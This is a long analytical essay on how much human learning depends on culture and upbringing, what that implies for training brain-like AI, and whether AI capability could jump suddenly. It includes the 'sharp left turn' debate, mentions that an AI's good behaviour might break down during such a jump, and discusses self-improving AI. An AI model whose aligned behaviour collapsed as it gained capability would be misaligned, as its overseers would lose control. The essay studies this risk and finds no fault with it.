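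Later work suggests that today's methods have difficulty learning from the kind of data a child receives. Bria Long, Michael Frank and colleagues built BabyView, a larger collection that grew to more than 800 hours of video from many families. Models improved with more of this video but still did worse than models trained on carefully selected pictures and text, especially at vision. A 2025 analysis by Alvin Tan, Long and others found one likely reason. Adults name things that a child can clearly see much less often than captions name things that are visible in the pictures companies use. Children must therefore either make better use of the moments when an adult does so or learn a good deal from the rest of their experience.

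Sam could also point, reach for the ball and ask for it, and adults would respond, while the model only had recordings of what had happened to him. The experiments so far cannot show how much of the remaining gap comes from this difference and how much from a worse learning algorithm.

### Agents that copy one another

Other researchers have tried to build learners that can take part in a culture. In 2023 Avishkar Bhoopchand, Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents in a simulated landscape of hills and obstacles. An agent earned points by visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which changed between tasks. It could find the order by trial and error or by following an expert who knew it.

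Following an expert is not the same as learning from one, so the researchers measured both. They compared the agent's score when the expert stayed throughout (A_full), left halfway (A_half) or never appeared (A_solo) with the expert's own score, E:

½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

An agent that ignores the expert scores 0. One that follows the expert perfectly but is lost as soon as the expert leaves scores 0.75 (½ + ¼). One that also remembers the route after the expert leaves scores 1.

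The best agents remembered the right route and continued on it after the expert left, even in landscapes they had never seen. They could also copy a human player, although they had trained only with programmed experts. The agents had no built-in rule for copying and learned it through ordinary rewards. To learn to copy, they needed several aids, including a memory, an extra task that made them keep track of where others were, and experts who sometimes disappeared. These aids resemble the starter kit in Heyes's theory of imitation. The experiment shows that imitation can develop this way in one simple world, but not that it does in babies.

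In 2024 Jonathan Cook, Chris Lu and colleagues tested whether agents could accumulate knowledge over generations, using puzzles such as memorising a sequence or finding a short route through several places. Each new agent could watch one from the previous generation but also had to explore for itself, since copying a route does not improve it. Later generations did better than earlier ones and eventually outperformed single agents that had the same total experience in one lifetime. One possible reason is that a network can get stuck in behaviour it learned early, while a new learner starts afresh and inherits only what its predecessor does well.

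The balance between copying and exploring mattered, as it did in Rogers's model of human copiers. During training, the researchers paired the agents with helpers who knew the answer but made mistakes, so that copying alone would not be enough. The tasks were tiny compared with anything in human culture, and each gave the agents a clear score that showed whether they had improved.

More recent experiments use language models, which have already learned from a large body of human writing. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a program for writing software rewrote its own code, and an archive kept the working versions so that later ones could build on any of them. Its score on a test of real programming tasks rose from 20 to 50 percent. The underlying language model stayed the same, so all of the improvement was in the code passed from one version to the next. The program improved less when the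 experiment was run without the archive, much as a society might if it kept only its latest designs. The experiment used automatic tests to compare versions, but no such tests exist for most of what a human society passes on.

### Learning from experience instead

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), want AI to depend much less on human records. Their April 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argues that imitation cannot take a system far beyond human ability, and that AI companies are running out of good human data in fields such as mathematics and programming. They expect future agents to learn mostly from long streams of their own actions and results, with rewards based on measurements such as a person's heart rate or carbon dioxide levels in the air.

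Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that helped reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated another hundred million, about a thousand times as many, by trying to prove things and having a computer check the results. It still depended on human knowledge, because people had written the proofs it started with and invented the system that checked its work.

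Sutton went further in a debate with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He denied that children learn mainly by imitation, and said he sees babies wave their hands and move their eyes to find out what happens, without anyone showing them how. He thinks people share most of their intelligence with squirrels, which get no schooling, and that culture is a small addition to it. Patel replied by citing Henrich's work and gave the example of hunting seals in the Arctic, which takes too many steps for anyone to work out alone.

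They were partly talking about different kinds of learning. Sutton's account fits the babies who learned from experience to avoid a steep drop, but not the five-year-olds who needed a demonstration before they could make a hook. Sutton does have a good point about how language models imitate. A model's training text gives it the exact word it should have produced, but a child who watches someone bend a pipe cleaner sees only the movement and its result, and has to work out how to make her own fingers do the same. Human imitation therefore depends on practice, but a system that could learn only from practice would still lack the information a demonstration provides.

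The programme has had some success since then. In October 2025 a DeepMind group that included Silver published a learning rule that a computer had discovered from the experience of many agents. Agents using this rule did better on a standard set of 57 Atari games than agents using rules that people had designed. This suggests that experience might improve the learning algorithm itself, which is what people who make the argument from the brain hope to find. However, the search used much more computation than a single agent needs.

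In language models, learning from experience has so far come after pretraining. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in January 2025 that its model R1-Zero had learned to reason through trial and error, with no human examples of reasoning at that stage. Its score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 16 to 71 percent. But it began as a model already trained on trillions of tokens, so it relied on human knowledge much more than the Go program did.

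In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues questioned how much such training adds. When models had only a few tries at each problem, those with the extra training solved more, but with many tries the original models solved at least as many. The training seemed mostly to help models find more reliably the solutions they could already find. Researchers at Nvidia soon reported that much longer training did produce solutions that the original model never found. If OpenAI's new proofs hold up, they will be further evidence that such systems can go well beyond what they read, though those systems also began with human text.

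Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company trying to build AI that learns without human data. It has raised around a billion dollars, but it does not seem to have published any result outside games comparable to AlphaGo Zero's.

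## How long an artificial upbringing would take

If engineers found a brain-like learning algorithm, they would have something like a newborn. Evidence from children suggests that a newborn's learning algorithm achieves little without an upbringing, and the AI would probably need something comparable. How long that took would depend on how much of the upbringing a computer could speed up.

### Turing's pupil and Chiang's digital pets

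The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write an adult mind by hand, provided they discarded none of their work. He proposed writing a program for a child's mind instead and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets". As a first approximation, he assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

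Turing knew that parts of the computers of his day worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but he treated this speed as a margin of safety rather than a way to shorten the schooling. He paid more attention to how teacher and pupil would communicate. He thought the machine could do without legs and eyes, because Helen Keller's education had shown that teacher and pupil only need some way to communicate in both directions. He thought rewards and punishments would be too slow by themselves, since each one carries so little information. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows to learn it. He concluded that the machine would need some kind of language early on.

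In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), people raise digital creatures called digients, which slowly learn to talk. A trainer who has looked after one for years concludes that it takes twenty years to create the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible". When owners leave their digients running without human company, the digients give up their lessons and drift about in groups.

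The trainer's claim comes from a story, so it is not evidence, but it is worth examining because it treats an amount of experience as a length of time. Data are incompressible if nothing shorter can reproduce them. If twenty years of experience were incompressible, a learner would have to go through all of it, but a learner running at a thousand times human speed could do so in about a week. Much of a childhood is probably compressible anyway, because it is so repetitive. The digients need twenty years mainly because the people raising them cannot speed up.

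### The computation in one childhood

Lifetime compute can be estimated in three steps.

1. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds.
2. Joe Carlsmith, in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second (additions or multiplications) could match a brain, given the right software.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 10²⁴ operations.

Carlsmith gives less than a 10 percent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ operations a second. At that rate, a childhood would take about 10³⁰ operations, so the estimate could be a million times too low.

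Ajeya Cotra used the same calculation in a 2020 report that forecast when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She called it the lifetime anchor, but she thought 10²⁴ operations would be too few. She multiplied the figure by about a thousand, partly because machines tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Her final median was about 10²⁸, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. She found the lowest values implausible because they implied that a project the size of AlphaStar, which used about 10²³ operations, could already have produced AI with that much impact. She gave the lifetime anchor only 5 percent of the weight in her forecast.

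Byrnes objected in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) that the factor of a thousand counts the same inefficiency twice, since Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into computer operations. He expects the true figure to be well below 10²⁴. He thinks engineers who understood the brain's algorithm could run it directly, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers far more quickly than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator. His reply to the AlphaStar comparison is that its developers could not have used an algorithm nobody had discovered. These are good replies if engineers come to understand the algorithm well. If they only manage to copy the brain's wiring without understanding it, they will have to simulate that wiring in detail, which is much slower.

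Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly twenty childhoods' worth by this estimate. If 10²⁴ operations per childhood is roughly right, companies have had enough computation for years but lack the algorithm, the upbringing or both. The computation an AI needs also falls as methods improve. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, attributes the forecast's late dates mainly to her assumption that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200 percent.

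### Faster, in parallel, and once for all copies

The simplest way to shorten the upbringing is to run the learner faster. At 1,000 times human speed, thirty years would take 11 days. The total is still 10²⁴ operations, but the computer now has to do 10¹⁸ of them every second. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so in the ideal case about a thousand would be enough, and AI companies have used tens of thousands of them.

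In practice, a learner spread over a thousand chips has to pass signals between them, and the chips may spend much of their time waiting. Byrnes's 2021 essay cites an estimate that the best supercomputers of 2015 could not quite carry a brain's internal traffic in real time, which would make a thousandfold speed-up hopeless. Byrnes, who says he is no expert on the subject, thinks this is too pessimistic because most connections in the brain are short. If each of 400 chips simulated a cube of brain 13.5 millimetres wide, most signals would stay on one chip, and by his rough count the traffic between chips would be about a thousand times smaller. He also uses AlphaStar as a guide. By his figures, it did about 10²³ operations in 14 days, so 10²⁴ would take 140 days at the same rate, which is about eighty times human speed. However, the final version of AlphaStar trained for 44 days, and if the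 10²³ operations took that long, 10²⁴ would take 440 days.

Developers could also run many copies of the learner, give each one different experiences, and merge what they learn. Today's neural networks already train this way. Each copy calculates how its connections should change, the software averages the changes, and all the copies continue from the result. People cannot average the changes in their brains like this. AlphaStar got through centuries of play in weeks, largely by playing thousands of games at once. According to a comment on *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, a learner with very varied experiences could use almost any number of parallel chips, though this would not guarantee fast training.

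Merging copies has two limits. First, some lessons depend on others, so one copy cannot master algebra while another is still learning to count. If a tenth of an upbringing has to happen in sequence, a learner at human speed needs at least three years, however many copies it has. Second, nobody knows whether a brain-like algorithm would allow merging. Two networks that have learned separately for a long time may store the same knowledge in different places, and averaging the networks can then destroy that knowledge.

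Copying an AI that has already grown up is the most reliable saving, because any computer can copy a file. Even Chiang's trainer accepts that duplicates are cheap once somebody has spent the twenty years. Cotra put the cost of 10²⁴ operations at about 10 million dollars in 2019. If an upbringing took that many operations and the developer made a million copies, it would cost 10 dollars per copy. Humans cannot be copied, so every generation has to learn to count again. But the copies would share gaps and mistakes, and each would still have to learn whatever its own job required.

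A developer would have to repeat the upbringing if the first attempt failed. Turing expected to teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Byrnes thinks one or two full-length attempts might be enough after many small tests, citing GPT-3, which he believes OpenAI trained at full size only once. Small tests may be less reliable for a learner that develops like a child. In her early months with the Kelloggs, the chimpanzee Gua did better than the child Donald on many tests, so those results would have been a poor guide to which of them would eventually learn more.

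### Two weeks, and on what machine

In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in 2025, Byrnes predicts that training from a random start to adult level will take "maybe a couple weeks". In a footnote, he assumes a speed-up of more than a hundredfold from faster running, parallel experience and less wasted time. At exactly a hundredfold, thirty years of experience would take 110 days, and fitting it into two weeks would require a speed-up of almost 800 times. Byrnes considers thirty years far too long, since some 15-year-olds program better than most adults and even they do not spend every minute learning. Fitting fifteen years into two weeks would still require a speed-up of about 390 times.

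Byrnes claims in the same essay that one consumer gaming chip would be enough for training, though he says in the footnote that this might take "many months", and he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he calls 10¹⁴ operations a second a very conservative upper limit for what a human-level AI needs, and gives the speed of one gaming chip, the RTX 4090, as 8.3 × 10¹³. The table shows how long thirty years of experience would take if every chip ran at full speed.

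| Hardware | Brain needs 10¹⁵ operations a second | Brain needs 10¹⁴ | Brain needs 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming chip | 360 years | 36 years | 3.6 years |
| Ten H100s | 3 years | 110 days | 11 days |
| A thousand H100s | 11 days | 26 hours | 2.6 hours |

Ten H100s could therefore do the training in a couple of weeks if the brain's work comes to about 10¹³ operations a second, a hundredth of Carlsmith's figure. That fits Byrnes's other guess, that training will take a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, or 2 × 10²² operations. Ten H100s could do that many in a little over three weeks, but one gaming chip would need more than seven years. So the two-week forecast and the claim about a gaming chip do not describe the same training run.

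Real chips may also fall well short of these speeds. A commenter on the hardware essay objects that a gaming chip reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, densely filled tables of numbers, whereas few of the brain's connections are active at any moment. Memory could be another limit. Byrnes estimates in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that a brain's learned information is at most about 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming card. If the AI needed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, it would need 100 terabytes, or more than 4,000 such cards.

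Large AI companies could supply enough computing power even if these estimates were quite far off. Even at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a thousand H100s running at a tenth of their top speed would do thirty years of the brain's computation in under four months. Computation is unlikely to be what makes an artificial upbringing slow, unless the brain does far more of it than Carlsmith thinks likely or the work cannot be spread over many chips.

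### What has to happen at human speed

A pupil running at 1,000 times human speed waits almost three hours, by its own clock, for a teacher who takes ten seconds to answer. An hour's practice with a real robot lasts about six weeks. If a share r of the upbringing has to happen in real time and the rest runs 1,000 times faster, the whole takes

30 years × (r + (1 − r)/1,000).

| Share in real time | Hours in real time | Whole upbringing |
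|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11 days |
| 0.1% | 260 | 22 days |
| 1% | 2,600 | 4 months |
| 10% | 26,000 | 3 years |

If just one percent of the experience has to happen in real time, that part takes ten times as long as the rest combined. A faster computer would then hardly shorten the upbringing.

Physical practice could be such a share. In 2021, Byrnes considered an AI that could grow up only by controlling one robot for tens of thousands of hours while it handled objects and talked to people. Even 20,000 hours would take more than two years around the clock. He thinks such a requirement is very unlikely. He expects developers to use videos, books and simulated worlds, with a little real practice at the end. He argues that if people can get used to virtual reality quickly, an AI should be able to adjust from a simulation to the real world. The comparison is imperfect, because designers make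 virtual worlds for people who already know the real one. An AI that had grown up in a simulation would know nothing about whatever the designers had left out.

Experience with robots suggests that simulated practice helps but does not carry over completely to the real world. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, replacing a small amount of physical practice with the equivalent of about 13,000 years in simulation. The simulation kept varying the cube's size, friction and other properties so that the program would learn to adapt. The real hand then solved about 60 percent of moderately scrambled cubes, but only 20 percent of the hardest ones.

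Human teachers are slow too, but a developer could hire many of them. A child who gets two hours of an adult's full attention every day for 18 years receives about 13,000 hours of it. One teacher working eight hours a day would need four and a half years to give an AI the same amount. A thousand teachers, each teaching a separate copy of the AI, would need 13 hours if the copies could merge what they learned. This would save much less time for lessons that build on one another.

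Slow experiments need not add much time to an artificial upbringing, because an AI could read the result of a ten-year trial in a few minutes, as a medical student does. Running a new ten-year trial would still take ten years, but that would be adding to the cultural inheritance rather than acquiring it. The exceptions are skills that people learn from the long-term results of their own decisions, such as managing a company. An AI could read about thousands of companies, but it would have to wait to find out whether its own plan had worked.

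### Building blocks and the internet

Byrnes wrote in his 2025 essay that if neuroscientists had a complete theory of the cortex, simulations based on it would be able to do everything people do, including invent new sciences. A commenter argued that even the correct algorithm would do nothing interesting without a good environment and others to imitate, and that a human brain first needs some 5 to 15 years of training from adults. A simulated brain might therefore fail for lack of an upbringing, even if the theory was right.

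Byrnes answered that clever, energetic people do not need to be forced through school. He said they will teach themselves mathematics or programming to an expert level if they have a library or an internet connection, and will write to an expert when they get stuck. The commenter pointed out that such people had still learned to speak and behave from adults, and that he knew of brilliant people with little schooling but none who had been feral children. Byrnes then changed his sentence to say that a complete theory *could* be turned into simulations with these abilities. He agreed that somebody would have to set up a suitable environment, but he did not expect this to be hard.

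His guess at a minimal environment is simulated tasks in which the young AI could move around and stack blocks, plus free two-way access to the whole internet, "especially YouTube". He thinks this would probably be enough to make the AI highly capable, given the right learning algorithm and rewards, but not to make it safe.

The commenter was right about what the algorithm needs, and Byrnes may be right about how easy it is to supply. His minimal environment contains most of what humanity has written down and billions of people who might answer a question, so it lacks very little of the cultural inheritance. It also costs almost nothing, since other people have already put the material on the internet. But nobody in it has the job of looking after the learner. The self-taught programmers in Byrnes's example had parents for the years before they could read, and he gives no example of anyone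 who went from birth to reading with only a screen. Even the children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language had one another's company.

### Mandarin from a person and from a screen

Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu published an experiment in 2003 that tested whether recordings can replace people in teaching babies the sounds of a language. Babies can at first hear the differences between sounds in any language, but by the end of their first year they get worse at hearing differences that their own language does not use. The researchers had Mandarin speakers read and play with nine-month-old American babies for twelve sessions of 25 minutes, five hours in all. Afterwards these babies scored about 66 percent correct at distinguishing two similar Mandarin sounds, compared with 57 percent for babies who had heard only English in their sessions. The Mandarin group did about as well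 as babies in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives.

Other babies had the same number of sessions but watched the same speakers and toys on video, or heard only the sound. The researchers detected no learning in these babies.

This result is weaker evidence against raising an AI on YouTube videos than it seems. The babies heard much the same sounds in each case, so the recordings did not lack information. The live speaker looked at them, waited for them and responded, and they paid more attention to her than to the screen. A computer program does not have to find a video interesting to learn from it. The model that Vong and Lake trained on recordings from Sam's head camera learned to connect words with objects, although nobody had spoken to it.

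A brain-like AI could fall between the two. If engineers copied only the brain's general learning algorithm, they could make the AI process every second of every video. If they also copied whatever makes a baby learn more from a person than from a screen, the AI might ignore the videos as the babies did. Byrnes's condition that the AI must have the right rewards is therefore important, because those rewards would have to make it pay attention to recorded strangers.

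The teacher also doesn't have to be in the room. In a 2014 study by Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff, two-year-olds learned new verbs from a live adult and from an adult on a video call, but not from a recording of an adult talking to another child. The adult on the call was only an image on a screen, but she responded to what the child did, and software can do that too.

The experiments with recordings cover a few hours and a narrow set of skills, and older children do learn from television. This evidence suggests that responsive company matters most at the beginning, when the learner cannot yet follow a recording or ask a question.

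### Language models as tutors

Turing had to assume a human teacher, but a developer today could use language models. They can answer questions at any hour, correct mistakes and make up exercises, and a company can run millions of them at once. A typical commercial model writes around 75 words a second, roughly thirty times as fast as people speak. At that rate, one tutor could take about a month to produce 210 million words, the number Patel assumes a person encounters by age 18. This is far short of a thousandfold speed-up, but several tutors could teach several copies of the AI at once.

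There is some evidence that they teach people well. In a 2025 experiment by Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues, Harvard physics students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a good class, and in less time. But the design seems to matter. In a study of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, those who used an ordinary chatbot for mathematics exercises did much better while they had it, but 17 percent worse than other students in a later exam without it, apparently because they had let it do the work. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this. All these students could already read and follow an explanation, so the results show little about teaching a beginner.

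Machines can also learn from other machines. In 2025 DeepSeek trained a smaller model on worked solutions written by its R1 model, and the smaller model scored 73 percent on a mathematics contest. When the company trained the same smaller model by trial and error instead, it scored 47 percent. Without R1's solutions, the smaller model would have needed much more practice to do as well. But unlike a newborn, it had already been through pretraining, and it learned by imitating text.

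A text-based tutor would be least useful at the start, because a baby-like AI could not yet understand words, and the tutor could not hand it a block or notice that it was looking at one. Developers would have to give the tutor a simulated body, or at least let it see what the learner saw. If Heyes is right that babies learn to imitate because adults copy them, the tutor would also have to copy the learner's movements. All of this looks possible, and it could run faster than real time, but nobody has raised an AI this way.

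Language models also pass on their mistakes. A child hears from many people who disagree, while a thousand copies of one tutor would all teach the same errors. The tutor's knowledge of the physical world comes mostly from descriptions and pictures, so it would be a poor guide to the things the learner could not practise in a simulation.

A critic of Byrnes, in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, suggests that developers could also skip some of the tutoring. They could modify the brain-like algorithm to learn partly by imitating the best available data, as language models do, using perhaps 10²⁶ operations. That is a hundred childhoods' worth of computation, but a company with enough chips could finish it in a few months. Byrnes thinks that brains learn very differently, and he may be right. A developer who wanted a capable AI quickly would still have good reason to try this, since the aim would be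 to get an adult's abilities, however the AI acquires them.

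## Whether dependence on culture makes a sudden jump in AI less likely

Human culture took thousands of generations to build up. People who agree about this history draw opposite conclusions about whether an AI that depends on culture would also improve gradually. Much of their argument is about a "sharp left turn", Nate Soares of MIRI's 2022 term for a point at which an AI suddenly becomes capable in many fields at once. Soares also expected the AI's good behaviour to break down at that point, which is a separate question.

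### What dies with each generation

Soares was thinking of human evolution. People landed on the moon although natural selection had never favoured good rocket engineers, so their abilities had spread far beyond what evolution selected for. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) denies that we can learn anything about AI from this. His argument also appeared as *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*

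1. Human ability took off when people began to pass on much of what they had learned to the next generation.
2. This was a change in transmission. Brains had been improving smoothly, and they did not suddenly become much better at learning.
3. AI developers already let each new model build on what came before, through the written record and through what they learned from earlier models.
4. A better learning algorithm would therefore not release a comparable store of wasted learning, so human history gives no reason to expect a comparable jump.

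The table compares what passes from one generation to the next.

| Learner | What the next generation gets | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Most animals | Genes, and a little learned behaviour | Nearly everything each animal learned |
| Humans | Genes, and part of what earlier people learned | The rest of what each person learned |
| Language models | Human text, program code, and the developers' experience with earlier models | The old model's trained connections, when developers start again from scratch |

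Pope estimates how much learning was lost because evolution could not pass it on. If a brain changes its connections twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion changes in the time evolution makes one small adjustment to the genes. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning reaches the next generation, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

This calculation is only an illustration. It treats each change in a brain as worth at least as much as a generation of natural selection, though many of those changes must record minor details, such as where somebody left a spear. If culture had always moved 100,000 times as fast as evolution, it would also be hard to explain why stone tools changed so little for hundreds of thousands of years. At first, people probably passed on far less than one part in 10,000 of what they learned.

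AI developers put most of their computation into one large training run, whereas evolution ran millions of small learners and deleted them. Developers do discard the trained connections when they start again, but Pope notes that each leading model uses several times as much computation as the last. If each one uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only a ninth as much as the newest. Saving everything they had learned would then be like adding about 11 percent to the newest model's training, which is very little compared with a factor of 100,000.

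Pope's conclusion therefore assumes that AI developers are not throwing away a huge amount of learning. That assumption was safer in 2023 than it is now. Language models now often reason at length about a problem, then start the next task without most of what they worked out. In the comments on Pope's essay, a reader asks whether this recreates evolution's wasteful arrangement. Another replies that developers can train a model on the contents of its reasoning, whereas evolution could never copy an animal's experiences into its genes. If developers enabled millions of copies of a model to keep and combine what they learn at work, and the model's abilities then rose sharply, Pope's assumption would be wrong.

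Pope does not rule out very fast progress, since AI systems might speed up AI research or collect their own new data much faster than human scientists do. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human take-off, because neither would suddenly release a learner many thousands of times faster than anything before it. In a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he says his objection is to using the human take-off as evidence for a jump in AI, and to using evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI development. If he is right, only people who expected a jump because of human evolution need to become less confident of one.

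### Did the brain change too?

The second step, that the change was in transmission and not in the brain, is the weakest. Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, objects that many animals also pass on what they learn, as when lion cubs watch adults hunt. If any such channel gave a species access to an enormous amount of unused learning, other species should have built civilisations too.

Pope answers that animals already pass on as much as those channels can carry. The cub gets a head start from what adults show it, but its own cubs will get only the same head start. In humans, the amount that each generation passes on can keep growing.

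That explains the difference between lions and people, but not how people came to have a channel that could grow. Kulveit suggests comparing this to a virus. An outbreak dies out if each infected person infects slightly fewer than one other on average, and spreads if each infects slightly more than one. Henrich's equation for skills has a similar threshold. A small change in the brain could therefore have started the take-off, even if it made each individual only slightly cleverer.

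Another commenter imagines that every animal could give its young everything it knew. Meerkats with all their ancestors' knowledge might still live like ordinary meerkats but be 30 percent better at it. The commenter calls this limit on how much knowledge can help a "knowledge ceiling" and doubts that it rose smoothly as human ancestors evolved.

Apes raised with human teaching are the closest thing to a test of this idea. Gua, Viki and Kanzi all learned far less than a child does, so better transmission alone cannot have turned an ape's abilities into a human's. Pope's account better explains the last 100,000 years, when people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with, as far as anyone knows, much the same brains.

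Even that is open to some doubt. One reader of Pope's essay points out that *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, in six separate places. He suspects that brains grew first and then took a very long time to evolve better organisation. This is speculation, since skulls show little of how a brain was organised. The warmer and steadier climate after the last ice age is a simpler explanation for why farming began in several places at roughly the same time, long after people had spread across the world.

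If a better brain had to come first, an AI could have access to all of human culture and still lack something it needs to use that culture well. Someone who believes this can accept most of what Pope writes about culture and still expect a jump.

### The library came first

Jacob Cannell, who has long argued that the brain is a general-purpose learning machine, and Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the dangers of AI, disagreed about this online. Cannell thinks that a human raised by animals would be just a smart animal. In his view, culture let people learn from something like the experience of everyone before them, instead of only one lifetime's worth. He compares this change to the shift from single-celled to multicellular life. He argues that it could happen only once and that AI will not repeat it, because developers already train AI on what people know.

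Ruthenis accepts that AI will not jump ahead by slowly building a culture of its own. But he thinks the existing cultural record would make a different kind of jump sharper, because an AI with the right algorithm could use it to "skip the hundreds of years of cultural evolution".

Our ancestors had capable brains long before they had much to learn from one another, so each improvement in the brain had a small effect at the time. For AI, the record of what humans have learned already exists. If the algorithm is the missing part, an AI that had it could start learning from that whole record at once, so the immediate effect could be much larger than that of any early improvement in the brain.

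The main dispute is whether AI systems lack anything important. Cannell thinks they don't. He argues that a mouse's brain already has all the main parts of a human brain on a smaller scale, and that AI systems began to match people when their training used about as much computation as a brain does. He describes their remaining weaknesses as mostly problems of efficiency, which engineers already know how to fix. Ruthenis thinks that size, data and design all matter, and that current designs can't pursue goals flexibly over time.

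One biological finding complicates Cannell's account. In 2013 Han and colleagues reported that mice with transplanted human glial cells, which support the nerve cells, did better at several learning tasks. If that result is right, human and mouse brains differ in more than size. When another participant raised the finding, Cannell admitted that he would not have predicted it, but suggested that the human cells might use more energy and so not be worth having in a mouse.

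A comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2*, another essay by Cannell, raises a more general objection. The arguments that brains are already efficient and that intelligence grows predictably with computation would also seem to rule out humans leaping ahead of other animals, yet humans did. Cannell can answer that culture caused that leap, but this again raises the question of why apes cannot use human culture.

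A reader of Pope's essay describes how a "culture overhang" (a large store of knowledge that AI systems cannot yet use properly) might work. He imagines giving copies of his 12-year-old self 1,000 years to read the whole internet. He thinks they would probably produce nothing useful, because they would not know what was worth learning or how to divide up the work. He thinks copies of his 19-year-old self would probably fail too, but might do extremely well. On this view, learners cross a threshold when they can direct their own education, and an AI that crossed it could reread everything and get far more out of it.

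Another reader doubts that this would happen suddenly. If an AI becomes good at telling valuable text from rubbish, its developers can use it to choose the training text for the next model, and each model will then improve a little on the last. People of moderate intelligence can also understand scientific reasoning without making great discoveries. Both objections are reasonable, and the story about the 12-year-old is only a guess. But it does identify a measurable quantity, namely how much more a better algorithm would learn from the same text.

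The little evidence on this is mixed. People need only a tiny fraction of the text that language models need, which suggests that a better algorithm could learn much more from the written record. Yet the combined models that Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained improved only about as much as they would have with five times the text. If researchers keep finding improvements of that size, Ruthenis will look wrong. A new type of system that was trained on the same text as its predecessors but was suddenly far better in most fields would count against Cannell.

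### Choosing ideas and keeping them

Byrnes thinks Pope left out two of the three things that made culture powerful. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he writes that progress requires people to produce and pass on ideas, select the good ones, and build further ideas on those. He accepts that language models can do the first. But if nobody selects the good ideas, false and useless ones spread just as easily. Byrnes's example is misleading AI-generated pictures in search results.

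To illustrate the other two, Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data. They can do this because they have a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they already know. Byrnes calls this sense discernment, and it improves with practice. Computers can check formal proofs, but no such checker exists for law, military strategy or running a business, where people have to rely much more on discernment.

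Byrnes also argues that the human take-off is still under way, rather than a single event that is now over. Someone who left the first modern humans alone for 100,000 years and then returned would find the modern world shocking. Byrnes is confident that another 100,000 years would bring an even greater shock, because people are still selecting ideas and building on them. An AI that could do the same without human help would keep advancing beyond what its training text contains.

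In reply to an earlier version of this argument, Pope wrote that a system can teach itself in any field where it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them, by producing many answers and training on the best. Existing models could already do this in any field where they had this gap, so he saw no reason for the ability to arrive all at once.

The two views differ most on fields where answers are hard to check. An imaginary sceptic in Byrnes's review says that people cannot reliably tell good ideas from bad ones in such fields either, since moral philosophy and economics have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. Byrnes replies that this is partly true but much too strong. The history of mathematics supports him, because people built it up for over two thousand years before computers could check their proofs.

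In January 2025 Byrnes wrote that publicly available models had none of this three-part ability to any significant degree, though unreleased ones might be starting to develop it. His main reason was that a person who notices a mistake can correct it permanently, while a model could correct itself only within one conversation or when its developers retrained it. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 make the claim about selection harder to defend. Fewer than half of the main results have a version that a computer can check. If most of the others are also correct, the model or its developers must have had some other way of telling good proofs from bad ones. The manuscripts are weaker evidence on whether a model can keep what it discovers and build on it.

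Byrnes would bet on a change more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years. His view would look wrong if AI systems gained the ability to select and accumulate ideas one field at a time, with each gain depending on a new automatic checker. Pope's view would look wrong if one new method brought that ability to fields with and without checkers at the same time.

### What nobody has written down

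*Limits to Learning* offers a different reason to doubt that a jump would go very far. It argues that a lack of data limits any learner, whatever its design. An AI can absorb everything people have written, but after that it has to learn by trial and error, and most attempts fail. Even very clever people rarely get far ahead of their culture. The essay's example is Einstein, who never thought of putting wheels on his suitcase. The essay also assumes that most people would rather have all the research papers of the next fifty years than an IQ of 200.

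The essay applies the same reasoning to an AI that rewrites its own program. It would have to learn by trial and error which changes help, and a bad change might destroy it. More thinking brings smaller and smaller gains when there is nothing new to think about. Physicists once made discoveries with backyard experiments, but now need machines that cost billions.

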